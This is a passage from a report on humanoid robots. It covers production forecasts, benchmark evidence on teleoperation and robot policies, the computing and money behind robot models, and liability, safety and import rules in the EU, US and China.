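Tesla has missed its earlier dates. In July 2024 Musk wrote on X that Tesla would be making useful humanoids in low volume for its own factories in 2025 and, he hoped, in high volume for other companies in 2026. Early in 2025 he told employees he hoped to build about 5,000 that year, but production fell far short, partly because of the trouble with the hands. A little over two years after Musk's post, Tesla expects to begin selling to other companies around the end of 2027, at least a year later than he had hoped.

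Agility also fell far short of its plan for thousands of Digit robots in 2025, although its factory in Salem, Oregon, has room to produce 10,000 a year. Planned capacity is therefore weak evidence of how many robots a factory will make.

### How fast output could grow

All these forecasts depend partly on demand for robots. To separate demand from manufacturing, some researchers have imagined that humanoids could suddenly do most physical work, so makers could sell every one they built.

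Todd bases his estimate of possible robot production on the car industry. Carmakers produce about 90 million cars a year at about 1,500 kilograms each, or 135 billion kilograms. If they switched to 80-kilogram robots and handled half as much material, they could make about 840 million a year, which Todd rounds to a billion. He thinks the switch might take less than five years, because car companies switched to making tanks and aircraft that quickly in the Second World War, but says it could take much longer.

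Weight is a poor measure of how hard something is to make. Much of a car's weight is pressed steel, while a humanoid needs dozens of precise gears, and current production of some of these gears would be enough for only 500,000 robots a year. One reader told Todd that comparable machines, such as surgical robots, are still largely built by hand, and that humanoids would take 20 years to go from the laboratory to mass production. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, since Denain and Rivière point out that precision gears don't require clean rooms or the extreme accuracy of computer chips.

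Denain and Rivière made two estimates of their own. The first uses past emergencies. American fighter production was growing by a factor of 1.25 a year before wartime mobilisation and 2.8 a year after it, so the growth factor itself became 2.2 times as large. Across the most comparable cases, it became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. Denain and Rivière then imagine that demand for robots jumps at the end of 2027, when makers are building 200,000 humanoids a year and doubling output every nine months. Output would already be growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, and the jump would raise this to between 3.5 and 5.5. Three years later, makers would be producing

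200,000 × 3.5³ ≈ 9 million to 200,000 × 5.5³ ≈ 33 million

humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière give the range as 10 to 30 million. A reply to Todd on the forum LessWrong, under *How quickly could robots scale up*, also used wartime aircraft as its model and guessed that output could grow about tenfold a year at first.

The second estimate, based on what makers would have to build, is lower. With unlimited funding, a new factory takes six to nine months to build in China, where Tesla's Shanghai plant produced its first trial cars eight months after construction began. A new factory takes more than two years in most Western countries, though converting an American car plant can take as little as six months. Companies would therefore spend much of 2028 building factories. Denain and Rivière think gear makers, which would also have to expand, could raise output 10- to 30-fold in an emergency,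 enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

By one estimate, the world could clearly reach a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Five to ten million is plausible, but more than 15 million would take unusual luck and probably robots with simple hands. Making 10 million a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory floor, or some 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, and 40,000 to 120,000 factory workers.

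The floor space figure is one of the weaker parts of the estimate. Denain and Rivière assume that Agility's factory could make 6,000 robots a year, 60% of its planned output, though it has never made close to that many. But the resulting figure of about 0.09 robots per square foot a year is similar to the 0.1 cars per square foot at car plants, and a humanoid is much smaller than a car.

Under ordinary demand, IDC forecasts shipments of more than 750,000 humanoids in 2030, about 40 times the 2025 total. Manufacturing alone would not rule this out, since it is at most half of what Denain and Rivière consider clearly achievable in an emergency. Finding buyers for that many robots may be harder. According to Sellers, the research firm Gartner expects fewer than 20 companies to be using humanoids in full production in factories or supply chains by 2028.

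## Finding out which obstacle holds deployment back

Gear makers could already supply about ten times as many humanoids as companies are shipping, and LinkerBot's founder estimates that most of the humanoids installed in the past year are not working. So a shortage of factories does not limit paid work today, though it could later. The table lists seven common explanations for the lag and what we would expect to see if each were the main cause.

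| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Scarce data | Robots do well on tasks with plenty of recordings, and more recordings keep raising success |
| Slow physical trials | Makers with many robots to test on improve much faster than makers with few |
| High reliability demands | Robots succeed nearly every time, but customers still keep someone beside them |
| Weak hands and sensors | A person controlling the robot can't do the job well either |
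| Costly production | Robots that work well go unsold because of their price, or buyers wait months for delivery |
| Safety approval | Robots work productively behind fences but can't leave them |
| Too little money or computing | Bigger budgets and bigger models raise success without new data |

These explanations overlap. Too little data makes a policy unreliable, an unreliable robot needs a helper, and the helper's wages make the robot expensive. A buyer who turns it down may blame the price when more data would have solved the problem. The most useful evidence comes from comparisons that change only one thing.

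### The teleoperation test

One such comparison is between a robot running on its own policy and the same robot steered remotely by a person. If the person can do the job at a useful speed, the body is good enough and the problem lies in the policy. If the person can't, the problem lies in the body, its sensors or the remote controls.

Positronic Robotics made this comparison for PhAIL, a public ranking of robot models that it launched in March 2026, as Robotics and Automation News (2026) reported. The job was to move objects one at a time from one tote to another, using a fixed arm with a two-jawed gripper. Positronic trained four models on recordings of the job. It tested them in random order, without telling the person running the test which model was in control. *Introducing PhAIL* gives the results:

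| Who did the work | Items per hour | Share of items moved | Time between interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, bare hands | 1,331 | 100% | – |
| Person, controlling the robot | 330 | 100% | – |
| π0.5 | 64 | 48.5% | 4.0 minutes |
| GR00T N1.6 | 60 | 47.7% | 3.9 minutes |
| ACT | 44 | 35.0% | 3.6 minutes |
| SmolVLA | 18 | 10.8% | 2.7 minutes |

The gap between bare hands and the best model is the product of two smaller gaps:

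1,331 / 64 = (1,331 / 330) × (330 / 64), or about 21 = 4 × 5.2

The arm, gripper and remote controls together make the work four times slower. Replacing the operator with π0.5 makes it about five times slower again. The policy is therefore the larger problem on this job, but a policy as good as the operator would still work at a quarter of a person's speed. Imitation alone would probably not make it much faster than that, although Physical Intelligence has shown that a robot can work faster than expert operators on part of a task after practising by itself.

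Customers' high reliability demands can't explain these results. A robot that needs help every four minutes would need it 120 times in an eight-hour shift, which even a lenient customer would reject. Newer models such as π0.7 and GEN-1 might do much better, but they were not in the test.

The results give some support to the data explanation. The models averaged 71 items an hour with wooden spoons, for which Positronic had 340 minutes of recordings, and 35 with batteries, for which it had 134 minutes. Across the four types of object, the correlation between recording time and speed was 0.96. But that is only four data points, and spoons may be easier to grip than batteries. The models were also sensitive to the layout. GR00T's completion rate was 22 percentage points lower when one tote blocked the external camera's view of the other.

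In Physical Intelligence's shirt-folding test, by contrast, π0.7 did about as well as experienced operators controlling the same arms, so the policy was not obviously the weak point. The arms, the controls or the operators' lack of practice on those arms probably caused many of the failures. There is less evidence for humanoids. Operators have done chores by controlling 1X's NEO, so its body can do them at least to some extent, but it would be more useful to know how many totes an hour Digit moves with and without an operator.

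The test can make a robot's body look worse than it is, because operators work without touch, judge depth poorly and tend to overcorrect, as The Robot Report explains. To check whether the gripper is the problem, a tester could have the same person repeat the job with a hand-held copy of it, like the devices that companies use to record training data. If the person worked almost as fast as with bare hands, the gripper would be good enough, and the problem would lie in the arm or the controls.

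Teleoperation can also make a robot's body look better than it is. For example, an operator can use a robot hand for an hour without discovering that its cables will fray within a month. At $26 an hour, a person who moves 1,331 items an hour by hand costs about 2 cents an item, while an operator who moves 330 an hour through a robot costs about 8 cents an item, before the cost of the robot. Sacra's *Shared Autonomy Over Teleoperation* compares staffing a teleoperated fleet to attaching a call centre to every robot.

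### Robots that already do paid work

Humanoids can also be compared with robots that customers already use. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) assessed the best robot of any shape for each of 14 tasks and found full commercial use in only two: picking up varied items in warehouses and inspecting things underwater.

Warehouse examples help test the explanations based on cost and safety. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, an arm on a wheeled base, unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people. Rivière and Denain estimate its price at $300,000 to $500,000, well above the $200,000 that Agility plans to charge for a Digit 5. Customers will evidently pay that much for a robot that works fast enough, so a high price alone doesn't rule out sales. The cost per item moved is a better guide to whether a robot will sell.

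Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that picks and stows goods at close to human speed, works in an area that people don't enter, which avoids most of the safety problem. Digit works behind barriers too, yet at GXO it seems to move only about ten totes an hour, so safety approval is unlikely to be its main obstacle there. Approval matters much more for jobs in homes, shops and shared aisles.

Rivière and Denain conclude that the main bottleneck is transfer, the ability to handle new objects, places and tasks without extensive retraining. Robots with ordinary hands do well when the job hardly changes. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, or about 35 an hour, with no human help and a 99.4% success rate. The company claims this is 60% of human speed, which implies that a person would fold about one napkin a minute, a slow pace unless the fold was elaborate. DYNA's robots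 also folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial customers in three months, 99% of them acceptably. The battery maker CATL claims 99% reliability at human speed for humanoids that plug connectors on floppy cables into battery packs.

These examples suggest that robots can do some skilled paid work without far better hands. They don't show that the same hands would be good enough for a home, where the objects change every day. Rivière and Denain found no robot that could cook a complete simple meal or assemble a piece of furniture, and most demonstrations of fine work involved a single object the robot had trained on.

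They consider speed a smaller problem because robots, though typically three to ten times slower than people, can work 20 hours a day. But working 20 hours instead of eight only makes up for being 2.5 times slower. At its PhAIL pace, π0.5 would move 1,280 items in 20 hours, fewer than a person moves by hand in one hour. The argument works better for housework, since few people mind if the laundry takes all afternoon.

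Humanoids also compete with other robots. Gartner (2026), a business research firm, says humanoids cost several times as much as wheeled robots designed for particular tasks, work more slowly, and spend more time out of service. A warehouse manager with a flat floor can often buy a better machine than a humanoid, so part of the humanoid lag has little to do with embodied AI in general.

### Computing and money

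Robot models are trained with far less computing than the largest AI models. Epoch AI estimated the computing used to train 26 models that control robot arms and hands. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, for example, took about 5.8 × 10²³ calculations, compared with 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI also compared the trend among the largest robot models with the trend for leading AI models of all kinds. In August 2025 the robot trend was at about 1% of the general one. That was roughly the level of Google's PaLM, a language model from April 2022, so robot models were a little over three years behind.

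Even these figures overstate the computing used for robot-specific training, because they include what was used to train any language or vision model inside the robot model. Epoch AI could separate out the robot-specific training for ten models, and the largest amount was about 10²³ calculations.

Epoch AI doubts that limited access to computing explains why robot models are trained with less of it than other AI models. Google, NVIDIA and Meta have trained both robot models and much larger models, so they could have used more computing on robots if they had expected it to help. Epoch AI suggests that scarce data, and perhaps hardware, prevents them from using more. This reasoning applies well to large companies but less well to start-ups. The figures stop in mid-2025 and omit some important models, including Gemini Robotics, because Epoch AI could not estimate how much computing they used.

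Experiments mostly support this view. In Xiaomi's tests, doubling the model's size helped less than doubling its gripper data. In *Neural Scaling Laws for Embodied AI*, Sartor and Thompson (2024) reviewed 198 papers and found that more computing still improves robots, as do more data and larger models. But a robot also has to run the model fast enough to move. Partly for this reason, most leading robot models have 5 to 14 billion parameters, while the largest language models have trillions, according to SemiAnalysis' *Where does a robot think*. SemiAnalysis considers it an open question whether scaling will help robots as much as it has helped language models.

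Lack of money was probably a bigger obstacle around 2021, when few investors wanted to pay for years of data collection and even OpenAI had closed its robotics team. Robotics companies still raise less than language-model companies. Figure AI announced more than $1 billion in funding in September 2025, while OpenAI had announced a single round of $40 billion that March. But a billion dollars would cover wages for many millions of hours of teleoperation. Tesla can spend far more than most start-ups but still has trouble making hands that last. More money would speed up data collection and testing, but the companies that already have it still face technical problems.

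### The self-driving precedent

Self-driving cars show how long it can take to get from demonstration to service even when the body is ready. A car easily passes the teleoperation test, because any competent driver can drive one at full speed. In 2005, five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course in a DARPA contest. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. Most of the work in those fifteen years went into sensors, software and proof of safety. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes autonomous vehicles as deployed at mass scale, while other robots still struggle in unstructured places.

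Fifteen years after Physical Intelligence's 2025 household tasks would be 2040, but humanoids differ from cars in ways that could make the process slower or faster, so this calculation is too simple to use as a forecast.

Several differences suggest that humanoid robots will take longer to deploy than self-driving cars. Rivière and Denain point out that a 10-centimetre error is harmless when a robot is crossing a room but not when it is reaching for a glass. Driving also requires avoiding contact, while handling objects requires controlling it. Carmakers can record steering and braking from ordinary drivers on their normal trips, in much the same machine that will later drive itself, whereas almost nobody uses a robot hand in daily life. Driving is also a single job, while makers want humanoids to do hundreds.

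Mistakes by humanoid robots often do much less harm than mistakes by self-driving cars. A car's first serious error can kill someone, while a robot in a fenced cell may only drop a tote. Customers can therefore accept less reliable robots and let them improve on the job. Humanoid developers also start with pretrained vision and language models, which self-driving car developers did not have in 2005.

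Waymo's use of remote workers is a better precedent than full teleoperation. The car stays in control and a person advises it when it encounters a situation it can't resolve, so one person can help many cars, as Sacra notes. This works only once robots are fairly reliable. If a robot ran for four minutes between problems, as π0.5 did in PhAIL, and each rescue took 30 seconds, one person could look after at most nine robots.

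### Whether better AI will close the gap

Language models have improved greatly since 2023, but each new release has had little visible effect on robots. *How frontier AI models could leapfrog*, by ameliakmichael, explains that progress in the two fields is only weakly connected. Robot models use a vision-language model mainly to understand instructions and recognise objects, and small ones already do this well enough. The one in π0 has 3 billion parameters, and the one in Figure AI's Helix has 7 billion. Planning is an exception, since a planner such as Gemini Robotics ER 2 can benefit directly from better general reasoning.

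AI can also help engineers build robot policies. In 2023, NVIDIA and university researchers introduced Eureka, a system in which GPT-4 writes reward functions for simulated robots. Its reward functions beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. Eureka saves engineers a lot of tedious work, but the resulting policy can still fail on a real robot if the simulator models friction inaccurately.

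ameliakmichael describes ways in which more capable AI could do much more. It might build simulators that reproduce contact accurately, recover hand movements from the video that already exists, or invent a better way to train robots. It might also control a robot by writing code and calling smaller models for the fast movements, which a start-up called Waddle Labs is trying to do. Any of these could get round the shortage of robot data, and progress could then be much faster than current trends suggest.

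Coding agents have become very useful in related fields but have not yet dramatically sped up robotics, which ameliakmichael takes as possible evidence that progress needs more real-world data. This evidence is preliminary, because agents that can work for many hours on their own are recent and robot projects are slow.

Physical trials limit the benefit. Suppose, for example, that a team needs five working days to write and train a new policy, then 75 hours of trials to show that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. With one robot working one shift a day, the trials take about ten days, so the whole cycle takes fifteen. The table shows what would happen if AI could write and train the policy in an hour, or if the team had ten robots.

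| | One robot | Ten robots |
|---|---|---|
| People write and train the policy | 15 days | 6 days |
| AI writes and trains the policy | 10 days | 1 day |

Adding nine robots saves more time than adding the AI, and the team gets the full benefit only with both. An AI might learn more than a person from each trial, but it would need just as many successes to prove the same failure rate by counting. The main effect of slow trials is probably to limit how often a team can find out whether a change worked. Slow trials explain slow progress better than they explain any particular robot's failures today.

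### Robots that build robots

Some researchers expect a much larger effect once AI can do all mental work. *The industrial explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes three stages. First, AI directs human workers, and physical output rises about tenfold within a few years. Next, robots replace the workers, and the stock of robots and factories could double about once a year with current physical technology. Finally, nanotechnology uses very small machines to build things.

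The first stage doesn't need humanoids, because people still do the manual work. Robots could therefore keep lagging behind software for some time even if Forethought is right about growth. *The industrial explosion* gets its tenfold figure by multiplying three rough estimates: a factor of 2 from higher output per worker, 3 from better-run organisations and 2 from having more manual workers. The product is 12, which Forethought rounds to 10. If the factors were 1.5, 2 and 1.5, output would rise only 4.5-fold.

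Other work estimates a similar speed for the robot stage. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses data on 398 American industries to calculate how fast an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it produced. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* also uses American data on what each industry buys from the others, and finds that a fully automated economy would double its physical output roughly every year. Because both use the same kind of data, their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent estimates would be. Assuming full reinvestment also gives an upper limit on growth, because people would want to consume some of the output.

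Denain and Rivière leave robots that build robots out of their production estimates, because the effect would matter only after companies had put many capable robots to work. Building a new plant in most Western countries also takes longer than the predicted doubling time, so construction would have to become much faster or most of the growth would have to happen in places like China. If about 4,000 humanoids do useful work today, reaching a million would take eight years even if the number doubled every year.

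AI Frontiers argues that AI capable of mental work could soon do physical work too, because the machinery is relatively straightforward to build. Tesla's experience with robot hands is evidence that it is not straightforward, at least for human engineers. AI engineers might solve the same problems faster, but to learn whether a new hand lasts, they would still have to run it for months or find a reliable way to speed up the wear.

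### Forecasts and how earlier ones fared

Forecasts for humanoids appear to differ more than they do, partly because they measure different things. Gartner counts companies that use humanoids in production, while IDC counts shipments for any purpose. In April 2026, IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* forecast more than 510,000 shipments in 2030. Sellers reported that the forecast had risen to more than 750,000 by October.

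| Source | Forecast | What it assumes or requires |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner | Fewer than 100 companies get beyond experiments through 2028, and fewer than 20 reach production | Dexterity, battery life and cost remain serious barriers |
| IDC, April 2026 | Over 510,000 shipments in 2030 | Growth of about 95% a year from 2025 |
| IDC, October 2026 | Over 750,000 shipments in 2030 | Growth of about 110% a year from 2025 |
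| Tesla | 20,000 Optimus robots a week, after at least a year | Tesla fixes the hands and finds uses for the robots |
| Rodney Brooks | No profitable use of even slightly dexterous humanoids for more than ten years | Current training methods can't replace touch |

Gartner and IDC could both be right. Growth of 110% a year would mean about 170,000 shipments in 2028. If factories and warehouses still took 18% of them, as in Counterpoint's figures for early 2026, they would receive about 31,000. Twenty companies could absorb that many by taking about 1,500 each. Gartner's limit of 20 still looks low, because Chinese makers are already placing robots on several manufacturers' production lines, though some of these deployments may count only as trials.

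Tesla's target is much harder to reconcile with IDC's forecast. At 20,000 robots a week, Tesla alone would make about a million a year, more than IDC expects from the whole industry in 2030. Humanoid production doubled about every six months from 2022 to 2025, and Denain and Rivière calculate that if this pace continued, there would be about 75 million humanoids in 2031. They consider this speculative, because production started from almost nothing and most buyers so far have wanted robots for research or marketing.

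Government policy adds uncertainty. If the US restriction on foreign-made robots stays in place until 2030, IDC expects the American humanoid market that year to be 58% smaller than in its main forecast. It expects Chinese makers to send more robots to Europe instead, so the effect on the world total would be smaller.

Robot makers' forecasts have a poor record. Agility planned for thousands of Digits in 2025 and shipped tens, and Musk's dates for Optimus have slipped by at least a year. His forecast for self-driving cars was off by more. In April 2019 he predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year, but Tesla didn't start offering paid robotaxi rides until June 2025, in one city and with a safety monitor in each car.

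Sceptics have also made mistakes. Benjie Holson more than halved his estimate of the wait for home robots after seeing robots do most of the tasks he had set. IDC raised its forecast of humanoid shipments in 2030 by almost half between April and October. Demonstrations and shipments have both grown faster than many people expected. Useful work has grown more slowly, and most of the makers' missed forecasts were about that. A shipment forecast is therefore poor evidence of how many humanoids will do useful work.

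## Deciding when robots need laws of their own

Courts can already decide who pays when a humanoid injures someone, even without a robot law. In 1979 an industrial robot killed Robert Williams, a worker at a Ford plant in Michigan, and a jury later ordered the robot's maker to pay his family $10 million. The harder questions are how a victim can prove what went wrong inside a learned policy, and whether lawmakers should write special rules before there are many accidents to learn from.

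### Injuries at work, in shops and at home

Suppose a humanoid falls on a warehouse worker in the US. The worker can normally claim medical costs and part of any lost wages from the employer's insurance without proving anyone was careless. In exchange, most states bar the worker from suing the employer. The worker can still sue the robot's maker, as Williams's family did. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, can also fine the employer. It has no standard for humanoids, so it would rely on general rules about guarding machines and the employer's duty to remove recognised serious hazards.

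This insurance doesn't cover a customer hurt in a shop. She could sue the shop for carelessness, such as running the robot in a crowded aisle against its instructions, and the maker for selling a defective product. In a home, the owner or renter takes the shop's place.

American product liability is mostly state law. A robot can be defective if it left the factory with a fault such as a cracked gear, if its design is unsafe, or if its maker gave too little warning. To prove that a design is unsafe, the victim must show in many states that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. That is difficult when the design is a policy with billions of parameters that nobody wrote by hand. An expert witness would probably compare the policy with an earlier version, or argue that the maker should have put a simpler safety layer around it.

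The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes such cases easier to bring. Member states have to write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on the market after that date. Four of its provisions matter most for robots:

- Software counts as a product, including an AI model that another company supplies.
- A maker is liable for defects in updates that it controls, and for failing to supply an update needed for safety.
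- Once a victim has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, once the victim has shown that this is likely.

The company can try to rebut these presumptions. The directive covers injuries and damage to private property, but not a loss of privacy alone.

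In China, an injured person can claim compensation from either the maker or the seller. Chinese law has long treated a product as defective if it fails an applicable national or industry safety standard, so the humanoid standards the government plans to write by 2028 could directly affect court cases. Until those standards exist, courts have no specific standard to compare a robot with when they decide whether it was unreasonably dangerous.

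### The EU's machinery rules and the AI Act

From 20 January 2027, the EU Machinery Regulation covers what a maker must do before it sells a robot, whereas liability law applies after someone is hurt. The maker must assess the risks, meet a list of safety requirements and document how it did so. For most machines, the maker can check its own compliance. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that until official standards for the regulation are available, makers must still assess risks using current technical knowledge.

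An outside body has to assess any safety function that relies on machine learning with "self-evolving" behaviour. Lawyers disagree about whether this covers a policy that stops learning once the robot leaves the factory. The maker of a fixed arm can avoid the question by keeping the learned policy out of the safety function. This is harder for a two-legged robot with a learned balance controller, because the robot needs that controller to come to a safe stop.

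It is also unclear whether the regulation covers every home robot. It excludes most household appliances, such as robot vacuums, which come under other EU safety laws. A maker might argue that a humanoid that only does housework is an appliance too.

The EU's AI Act would have added a second set of duties for machines that use AI for safety, covering matters such as training data and human oversight. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this in July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, the AI Act's technical duties for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the machinery rules.

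AI in some other products stays under the AI Act, with duties that start on 2 August 2028. Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives toys as an example. A small humanoid sold as a toy could therefore face those duties directly, while a 65-kilogram factory humanoid would not.

According to Caroli's *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (2026), the European Parliament had wanted to exempt all such products, arguing that they already face heavy regulation and that a second layer would duplicate work. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* objects that the change leaves a gap of up to two years. It describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI braking system fails to detect a person, with no record that would let the driver find out why.

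The gap is smaller than this example suggests. The Machinery Regulation already requires makers to keep a record of safety software versions for five years and, for self-evolving systems, data on safety decisions for one year. But makers keep these records for the authorities, so the driver would have no direct right to see them. The regulation also has no equivalent of the AI Act's rules on training data.

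### The American import rule

The most important American rule written for mobile robots so far is about national security. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves most electronic devices before they can go on sale, added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of security risks. Devices on the list can't get new approvals, so makers generally can't import or sell new models.

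The rule applies to robots that move along the ground and can work at a distance from their operator. To be covered, a robot must also weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), sense its surroundings, run control software and have a network connection of at least 200 kilobits a second, according to The Hacker News' *FCC Blocks New Foreign-Produced Robots and Power Inverters Over Cyber Risks* (2026). Robot vacuums and lawn mowers are included along with humanoids and four-legged robots, as National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* points out. The rule excludes fixed industrial arms, road vehicles and medical devices.

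Whether a robot counts as domestic depends on where it and its components are made, regardless of its maker's nationality. It must be manufactured in the US, and American components must make up more than 65% of its component costs, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029, according to Crowell's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026). A humanoid assembled in California with only Chinese actuators would probably count as foreign, because actuators are such a large part of the cost. Agility says about 75% of Digit's parts are American. If those parts make up the same share of its component costs, Digit passes today but would be right at the limit in 2029.

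The exemptions are broad:

- Companies can go on selling models that the FCC had already authorised, and people can keep using robots they own. The rule doesn't affect federal purchases, according to the FCC (2026).
- Makers can update the software of authorised models to fix security flaws and keep them compatible until at least 1 January 2029.
- Companies can still import robots purely for research and development, Digital Trends' *The US is trying to kick foreign robots out* reports.
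- The Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, can approve a robot or a whole class of robots. Applicants must include a plan for moving production to the US. Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) lists approvals for a floor cleaner and several automated warehouse vehicles, among others.

The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026) justifies the rule by citing dependence on foreign supply chains and the danger that someone could spy through the robots or take control of them. It does not cite injuries from falls or faulty grips, so an American robot could still get an authorisation even if it often fell over, though the rule bars foreign robots however safe they are on their feet.

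Evidence supports the security concern. The government's security agencies cited UniPwn, a set of flaws that gave researchers full control of several Unitree robots, including the G1 humanoid. An attack could spread from one robot to others nearby over Bluetooth. The agencies also cited a researcher who found in early 2026 that he could access the cameras, microphones and floor plans of thousands of household robots, reportedly as many as 7,000.

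But place of manufacture is a crude measure of security. An American robot can have the same kind of Bluetooth flaw, and a foreign model with known flaws can stay on sale if the FCC authorised it before July. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will instead apply security requirements to makers of connected products wherever they build them. The Act does little to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, the other American concern.

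The rule's supporters and critics also disagree about its effect on industry. The American robot companies Agility and Nori Robotics welcome protection from cheaper Chinese competitors. But in *Ban The Robots, Hurt The Robotics Industry*, the analyst Scriven expects the rule to slow American humanoid makers. ABI Research's *From Drones to Robots* predicts that universities and start-ups will run short of cheap robots for experiments.

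Trade restrictions may follow. On 28 October President Trump declared that imports of robots, industrial machinery and their parts threaten national security. His proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (White House, 2026), sets no tariffs yet. It orders trade negotiations, with a report to the president due around 26 April 2027, according to Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026). Unlike the FCC rule, the proclamation could lead to tariffs on fixed robot arms and on parts that American humanoid makers import.

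### Bills and state laws

Bills in Congress have also focused on security. According to Cleary's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026), the House version of the annual defence bill includes a measure against humanoids from "foreign adversaries". Another proposal, the American Security Robotics Act, would stop federal agencies from buying or operating ground robots from Chinese companies. It would thus cover federal purchases, which the FCC rule does not restrict.

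State laws have dealt with narrower problems. In 2017 Virginia became the first state to allow delivery robots on pavements, weighing up to 50 pounds and travelling at up to 10 miles an hour. Pennsylvania later allowed robots of up to 550 pounds. Some states require the operator to carry $100,000 of liability insurance. A Massachusetts bill first filed in 2023, with support from Boston Dynamics, would ban mounting weapons on robots. These measures leave injuries caused by a household humanoid to general liability law.

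Delivery robots are still a useful precedent. Lawmakers waited until companies wanted to put a particular machine in a particular public place, then set limits that a police officer could check. A weight limit would also be easy to apply to humanoids, but a simple rule about how well a robot must grip a pan would be harder to write.

### A dropped pan

Suppose that in March 2027 a couple in Lyon rent a new humanoid from its maker. On Monday the maker updates the robot's control policy. On Thursday the couple ask the robot to clear the cooker, and it gets stuck. A remote worker, employed by a contractor in another country, steers the robot's hand to a pan of hot oil, closes the fingers, and returns control to the policy. As the robot turns, the pan slips and burns a visiting friend's foot.

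| What caused the drop | Who is probably liable | What the visitor must show |
|---|---|---|
| The updated policy loosened its grip | The maker, and the model's developer if it is a separate company | A defect that caused the burn |
| The remote worker chose a bad grip | The contractor, and possibly the maker | Carelessness, under national law |
| The couple ignored a warning about hot oil | The couple, or their insurer | Carelessness, under national law |

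If a defect and the couple's carelessness both contributed to the harm, the visitor could claim the full amount from the maker, which could then try to recover some of it from the couple. The rental contract can't take away her rights under the directive.

The least settled part of the case is how the law would treat the remote worker's role. The directive covers digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions. A court could decide that remote steering is such a service, because the robot can't finish some chores without it. Or it could decide that the worker was providing ordinary human labour, which the directive doesn't cover. It may be simpler for the visitor to argue that a robot is badly designed if it takes back control without checking its grip on a pan of hot oil, even if the worker closed its fingers.

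In the US she would have similar claims under state law. Many states apply strict liability to companies that rent out products as well as those that sell them, so the maker couldn't avoid it just by keeping ownership of the robot.

To find the cause, investigators would need to know which software version was running, who was in control at each moment, which commands arrived and how late, how hard the fingers pressed, and what the cameras recorded. They could then run the old and new policies on the same camera images. A policy that uses flow matching starts from random noise, so a single replay would prove little. If the old policy chose too weak a grip in 10 of 1,000 replays and the new one did so in 150 of 1,000, that would be strong evidence against the update, though the replays couldn't show whether a firmer grip would have saved the pan.

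A court can order a company to hand over only the evidence it has, so such an order won't help the visitor if the maker recorded nothing about who was in control. A maker might therefore prefer to keep few records, although the visitor could still ask the court to presume a defect on the grounds that proof is too difficult. A legal duty to log every change of control would remove this incentive, and the log would take up almost no storage.

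Different people can see different parts of the evidence:

- The remote worker saw the kitchen live, including the visitor, who may not have known that anyone was watching.
- The visitor can ask for a copy of video that shows her under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR. The company may have to blur other people first.
- The couple can ask for data that the robot generated under the EU Data Act, which covers renters as well as owners. This should include readings from the motors, but it is less clear whether it includes video.
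- The authorities can demand the safety records that the Machinery Regulation requires.

The maker may also want to use the recording as training data. It would need a legal basis under the GDPR for using video of the visitor, and the couple can't consent for her. American privacy law varies more by state. In California, for example, using a robot's microphone to record a confidential conversation without the consent of everyone in it can be a crime.

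The case of Cruise, a self-driving car company, shows why access to video shouldn't depend on the company's goodwill. In October 2023 one of its cars in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California's motor vehicle department said Cruise had at first not shown it the full video, and it suspended the company's driverless permits. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators and paid a $500,000 criminal fine.

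Rules for remote driving are also more developed than those for operating robots remotely. Since December 2025, Germany has let companies drive cars by remote control in approved areas if they meet requirements for driver training and equipment. EU law has no comparable licence for remote robot operators, even for work near hazards such as a hot cooker.

### The case for acting early and the case for waiting

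Lawmakers deciding when robots need their own laws face what is now called the Collingridge dilemma, which the British researcher David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early on, but nobody knows then what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology is so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive.

The best argument for acting early is that safety rules take years to write. ISO expects to spend three years on its standard for robots that balance. If annual humanoid shipments grow at about 110% a year, as IDC's forecast implies, they will rise about ninefold in that time (2.1³ ≈ 9.3).

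Some design choices are also hard to reverse. A maker can add a log of control changes through a software update, but it would have to recall robots already in people's homes to add a second circuit for cutting motor power. Homes also lack the trained staff who keep people away from robots in a factory. Young children won't read the manual, and families don't do risk assessments before having guests over.

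Shelton told US senators that safety often lags behind technical ability, as it did with self-driving cars. He proposes gaining experience in controlled workplaces first, using industry-led standards. That is sensible for Agility, whose customers are warehouses and factories, but it doesn't protect people from a company that starts in homes.

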